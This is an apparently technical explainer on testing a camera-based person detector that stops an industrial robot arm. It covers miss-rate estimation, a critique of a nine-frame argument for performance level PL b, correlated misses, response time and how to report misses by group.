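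The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort. In one of Pal and colleagues' datasets, the same 1,533 recordings of human movement fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity, 44 when the sensor's tilt was added, and 78 when intensity was added too. Finer sorting usually leaves more kinds with a single example, which raises the estimate. Reviewers should keep the same categories from month to month, or they won't know whether a change in the estimate comes from the hall or from their sorting.

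The estimate is also rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of samples, assuming the samples are independent. For 500 approaches, the square root of this error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate of 2.4 per cent. The error is often smaller in practice, but the estimate is better for following a trend than for proving that a list is nearly complete. Recordings from the day shift alone would also leave out the night cleaners.

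The choice of what to record must not depend on the detector. If the system saves video only when it detects a person, reviewers will never see the people it misses. The builder can save video whenever the any-object sensor responds, and also during some randomly chosen periods in case that sensor misses someone too.

Finding a missing dimension is harder than finding a missing value, because reviewers may not notice what is unusual about the scene. Inconsistent results can reveal a missing dimension. Suppose the detector finds kneeling workers in grey overalls on most days but misses them on a few, although every listed condition is the same. Some unlisted condition must differ, such as a wet floor that reflects the lamps.

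### Reopening the plan after a near miss

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes many workplaces and roads as "open worlds", in which a system will encounter new things even within its stated operating conditions. It concludes that such systems need a continuous process for detecting new cases, collecting data on them and retraining. Automatic detection of new cases will not be enough, because a network learns mainly the features it needed for its training task and may miss what is new about an object.

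The hall therefore needs other ways to find misses. These should include reviewing every stop that the any-object sensor triggers without a report from the person detector, and every worker's report that the arm came too close.

After a near miss, the builder can proceed as follows.

1. Keep the arm stopped or at a safe reduced speed, and save the recordings from all sensors.
2. Establish whether the detector missed the person, reported them too late, or reported them in time while another part failed.
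3. Compare the case with the written definition, including its assumptions about speed and stopping time. Change the definition if it gives the wrong answer or none.
4. Check whether the test plan lists the case. If it does, find out why the tests did not reveal the problem. If it doesn't, add a value or a dimension.
5. Stage the case again with different people, along with similar cases, and decide whether the system needs retraining or another protective measure.

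The third step matters even when the detector works correctly. Suppose a worker rides an electric scooter towards the arm at 4 metres per second. Even if detection and stopping take only the planned 0.7 seconds, the rider covers 2.8 metres in that time, and the detection zone extends only 1.4 metres beyond the arm's reach. The builder has to keep scooters out, enlarge the zone or slow the arm, because more pictures of scooter riders would not help.

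Adding a dimension can reveal a gap in a seemingly complete test plan. If the tester adds "floor dry or wet" and all earlier tests took place on a dry floor, the number of pairs rises from 341 to 399. The earlier tests cover 370 of these, so pair coverage falls from 100 to 93 per cent. Each of the 29 missing pairs combines a value already on the list with a wet floor, so none involves a new posture or type of clothing.

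Retraining the detector on the near miss may also make it worse in situations it used to handle well. The tester therefore has to repeat the earlier tests as well as run the new ones, and needs fresh recordings of the near-miss situation. A builder with the same system in several halls should add the case to the test plan for every hall, because a posture that occurred once in one hall may be routine in another.

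## Calculating whether the miss rate is low enough

After testing, the builder has to decide whether the detector missed few enough people to meet the required performance level. A detector test usually counts misses per person shown in an image, but a performance level limits dangerous failures per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues published a test result for the robot arm and a calculation linking that result to their target.

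### The nine-frame argument

Their test set contains 2,520 frames with 7,532 person annotations. The detector missed 1,897 of them:

miss rate = 1,897 / 7,532 ≈ 0.252

This miss rate is probably higher than the rate in everyday work because the team deliberately collected difficult scenes. It is also the rate for the learned detector without the motion detector.

PL b requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that a miss rate of 0.25 does not meet this target. They propose combining consecutive frames, so that the system overlooks a person only if the detector misses them in every frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a person in all *n* frames is 0.2518ⁿ. Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is still too high, and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. They conclude that nine frames are enough, provided that the frames are statistically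 independent and the detector makes no systematic errors.

The formula also holds only if a single detection in nine frames stops the arm. If the control logic required detections in at least five of the nine, the system would miss a person 5 per cent of the time, even with independent frames. But a system that reacts to single detections must produce very few false detections. If one frame in a thousand contained a false detection, at ten frames a second the arm would stop needlessly about every 100 seconds.

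### Per frame, per approach and per hour

IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, gives a range of at least 10⁻⁵ but less than 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour for PL a, the least strict level. For PL e, the strictest, Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. The last two columns of the table use the upper limit of each range, and the final column also assumes, for illustration, that people approach the arm ten times an hour.

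| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous running per failure | Missed approaches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 | 1 in 1 million |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 | 1 in 10 million |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 | 1 in 100 million |

ISO 13849 used to call the hourly figure a probability. The new edition calls it the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour", according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV). The calculation is unchanged, but the new name makes the unit clearer. *Assignment of safety integrity requirements*, a technical report on setting safety targets, also lists probability and event rate as different types of parameter.

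The nine-frame result is a probability, namely the chance of overlooking one person during one series of nine frames. To get an hourly rate, the builder has to multiply it by the number of approaches per hour:

10 approaches per hour × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ missed approaches per hour

This is four times the PL b limit. The team's comparison is correct only if people approach the arm no more than about twice an hour. DGUV reports that the specification of each safety function must now state how often the machine needs it, so the builder has to count the approaches in the hall.

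If the frames were independent, this error would be easy to correct. Using eleven frames instead of nine would reduce the rate to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, well within the PL b limit.

The required performance level already depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid an accident, as the accident insurers' research institute explains (IFA, 2017). The builder therefore cannot lower the rate by arguing that most overlooked workers would step aside in time, because that would count their chance of avoiding the accident twice.

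### Workers whom the detector keeps missing

If misses are independent, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next frame more likely. Independence is plausible when random image noise causes the misses, but not for the person tying a shoe in Kurzidem and colleagues' example. Someone who takes ten seconds to tie a shoe appears in 100 frames at ten frames a second, nearly all showing the same bent back from the same angle.

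Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 2 per cent of people in every frame because of their posture or clothing, and that its other misses are independent. To keep the overall miss rate at 25.18 per cent, it must miss everyone else in 23.65 per cent of frames. The chance of overlooking a person over *n* frames is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2365ⁿ

| Frames combined | All misses independent | 2% of people always missed |
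|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 2.0% |
| 30 | practically zero | 2.0% |

Adding frames cannot reduce the miss rate below 2 per cent of approaches. At ten approaches an hour, the system would miss someone every five hours on average, a rate 20,000 times the PL b limit. To meet that limit, the detector could persistently miss no more than one approach in a million.

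The published miss rate does not determine how large the persistent share is. A detector that missed everyone in every fourth frame would have a miss rate of 25 per cent, but it would overlook nobody over nine frames. If everyone appeared in equally many frames, a detector that missed the same quarter of the people in every frame would also have a miss rate of 25 per cent, but it would overlook those people however many frames the system combined.

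The builder can use the test recordings to check whether misses are independent, if the recordings contain unbroken sequences. If misses were independent, the expected number of runs of nine misses in a row among 7,532 annotations would be at most about 0.03 (7,532 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶). Finding even one such run would be strong evidence against independence.

The builder can also count how many misses are followed by another miss in the next frame. If misses were independent, this would be about 25 per cent of them. If it were 90 per cent, and each miss depended only on the frame before, the chance of nine misses in a row would be 0.2518 × 0.9⁸, or 11 per cent. The system would need 98 frames, almost ten seconds of video, to bring the chance of a miss in every frame below 10⁻⁵.

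Kurzidem and colleagues do not report either count. But they identify occlusion, unusual poses and unexpected appearance as weaknesses of the detector they tested, and their nine-frame argument holds only for a detector without such weaknesses. They plan to investigate remedies in the next phase of development.

### How far a person moves in nine frames

At an assumed ten frames per second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.44 metres, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 1.8 metres.

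The earlier example allowed 70 milliseconds for processing and 400 for stopping. With these figures, the result from the ninth frame may arrive 970 milliseconds after a hand enters the detection zone, and the arm may not stop until 1.37 seconds after entry. By then the hand could have moved 2.74 metres. The zone around an arm with a reach of 1 metre would need a radius of 3.74 metres instead of 2.4, and would cover almost two and a half times the floor area. In a busy hall, many more people would enter the larger zone and stop the arm.

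If the builder keeps the smaller zone, the system has time for only two frames. Even if misses were independent, the detector would miss a person in both frames on 6.3 per cent of approaches (0.2518²). At ten approaches an hour, that is about one missed person every hour and a half.

A faster camera helps less than the formula implies. At 30 frames a second, nine frames take 0.3 seconds, but a walking worker moves only 5 centimetres between frames. Consecutive images are therefore more alike, so a detector that misses the worker in one is more likely to miss them in the next.

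Looking for people earlier is a better solution. If the cameras also cover 3 metres of floor outside the detection zone, a walking worker appears in about 18 frames before entering it. The system can combine these frames without delaying the stop. However, this does not help a worker who steps out from behind a crate at the edge of the zone, or someone already kneeling beside the arm when it restarts.

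### What an hourly failure rate measures

The hourly figures describe hardware that fails at random times. For example, a relay that runs continuously and fails dangerously once every 30 years on average has a rate of 1 / (30 × 8,760 hours), or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In a draft technical report on such calculations, ISO assumes constant failure rates and leaves users to check that this fits their system.

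A detector that cannot recognise people bending over does not have a constant failure rate of this kind. It has this weakness from the first day and misses a person whenever someone bends over near the arm. If that happens twice an hour in one hall and once a month in another, the same detector will fail hundreds of times as often in the first hall, so no single failure rate on a data sheet could be right for both.

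A builder who knows the mix of approaches in one hall can still estimate the hourly rate of missed approaches there. But this average can hide the danger to an individual. A fitter who kneels beside the arm every morning may be missed every time, while hundreds of successful detections of other workers keep the average low.

IFA points to separate measures for avoiding and controlling systematic faults like this one, and the hourly figure does not reflect those measures. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition requires a functional safety management plan to prevent such failures. The edition's software chapter contains no specific requirements for AI. A builder could therefore correctly calculate PL b for the cameras and computer without any evidence that the detector recognises a crouching worker.

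Hardware engineers call the problem with the nine-frame calculation "common cause failure". Two channels that do the same job may both fail because of dirt, heat or a short circuit, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure probabilities. ISO 13849 has a points system for countermeasures, and IFA explains that designs with two channels need at least 65 of 100 points. Nine frames from one camera share the same lens, lighting and network, and usually the same posture and clothing, so they have far more common causes of failure than two well-separated channels.

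Self-tests do not solve the problem either. DGUV reports that, for one type of control structure, the system must test itself at least 100 times as often as the machine needs the safety function, or immediately whenever it is needed. If people approach the machine ten times an hour, the first option requires a test at least every 3.6 seconds. Each test could run the detector on a stored picture of a standing worker to check that the computer and the network still work, but the detector could pass every time and still miss a kneeling worker.

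Kurzidem and colleagues accept that nobody can collect enough test data to prove safety by measurement alone, so they suggest also checking properties such as resistance to noise. In their example, adding very slight noise to clear images must cause no more than 0.01 per cent new errors. This check is useful for finding unstable detectors, but a detector that misses everyone who bends over could still pass it, because noise causes no new errors on people the detector already misses.

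### Loss of detection and decision probability

The nine-frame calculation combines two questions that IEC TS 62998-1, one of the documents behind the team's target, treats separately. The first is whether the sensor can detect the person at all. The specification defines a "loss of detection capability" as an event in which the sensor fails to detect within its stated limits of use, and one table sets limits for such losses caused by environmental interference. The second is how far the machine can rely on a particular output, such as "nobody present". Another table gives the minimum "decision probability" for such outputs and the minimum "coverage probability" for measurements.

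Nehrkorn and Glieden (2019), of the sensor maker SICK, give the example of a performance class B sensor, equivalent to PL b, in *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LiDAR*. It has a demand rate of once an hour, a measurement uncertainty of 40 millimetres and a coverage probability above 1 − 10⁻⁵, so the true position would lie outside the stated margin in fewer than one measurement in 100,000. At one demand an hour, this matches the upper limit for PL b, but at ten demands an hour the sensor would need a coverage probability of 1 − 10⁻⁶ to stay within the same limit.

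Nehrkorn and Glieden list a separate check for loss of detection, in which the manufacturer must show either that no dangerous failure occurs or that losses stay within the limit for a defined demand rate.

A detector can give the correct output in most frames and still miss every person. If the zone is empty in 99 per cent of frames, a detector that never reports anyone is correct in 99 per cent of them. Combining frames can make the output "nobody present" more reliable when misses are random, but it does not help detect a worker whom the network does not recognise.

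Combining frames also takes time. IEC TS 62998-3 does not allow detection algorithms to lengthen the response time beyond the manufacturer's limit. A builder who adopts a nine-frame rule therefore has to recalculate the response time and the zone. IEC will probably keep the two tables separate, since it did so in the 2026 draft of the new standard.

### Reporting misses by approach and by group

Testers should count misses by approach in the arm's test report, as in the arm's requirements. The table uses invented numbers to show how results might look for four groups.

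| Group | Approaches | Misses | Miss rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or standing | 1,200 | 0 | 0% | 0.25% |
| Carrying a large box | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Kneeling | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Bending over, as if to tie a shoe | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% |
| All approaches | 2,000 | 19 | 0.95% | 1.4% |

The upper limit is the highest miss rate compatible with the result at the stated confidence, assuming independent approaches. If the requirement allows 1 per cent in each group, only walking and standing pass. The detector missed people carrying boxes in two of 400 approaches, a measured rate of 0.5 per cent, but with two misses, 400 approaches are too few to show that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Kneeling and bending over need further work on the detector or another protective measure.

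A report that gave only the overall miss rate of 0.95 per cent would seem to show a pass. The tester could also lower this rate without changing the detector, by recording more people walking. The summary should therefore give the result for the worst group first: "The system missed 12 of 100 approaches by people bending over, and the true rate may be as high as 19 per cent."

When a report covers many groups, some of the upper limits may be too low by chance. With 20 groups and 95 per cent confidence for each, about one of the 20 limits could be too low. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 20 at once, the tester can use 99.75 per cent for each. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent then requires 597 approaches per group without a miss, instead of 299.

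Some conditions vary continuously, such as the visible share of a body. Ameyaw et al. (2021) point out that common measures of classifier performance do not directly account for the influence of such parameters. They adapt the probability of detection method, which relates the chance of a detection to the parameter. For the arm, a curve of the miss rate against visible height could show that detection starts to fail at 60 per cent visibility, which a single "partly hidden" group would conceal.

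The report should also give the counts behind each percentage. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend reporting absolute numbers of misses and false detections, because a combined score can hide systematic errors. *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft European standard for evaluating computer vision, calls for full transparency about how testers calculate their measures, and covers special cases such as division by zero. If a listed group contains no approaches, its miss rate is 0/0, and the report should state "not tested" instead of 0 per cent.

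For each group, the tester should also report the slowest detection and the longest period in which the system stopped detecting someone. Two groups with no misses may have very different safety margins if the slowest detection took 120 milliseconds in one and 290 in the other.

The builder can then calculate the hourly rate of missed approaches in the hall. If approaches there had the same mix as those in the invented test, ten an hour at a miss rate of 0.95 per cent would mean 0.095 missed approaches an hour, or about one every ten and a half hours. This hourly rate is 9,500 times the PL b limit.

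Testing alone could not demonstrate PL b, even for a far better detector. To show with 95 per cent confidence that there are fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the builder would need about 300,000 hours of representative operation without a miss. That is 34 years of continuous running, or 3 million approaches at ten an hour. A claim of PL b for the arm's stop function therefore has to rest largely on protection that works when the detector misses someone, such as an any-object sensor with its own rating.
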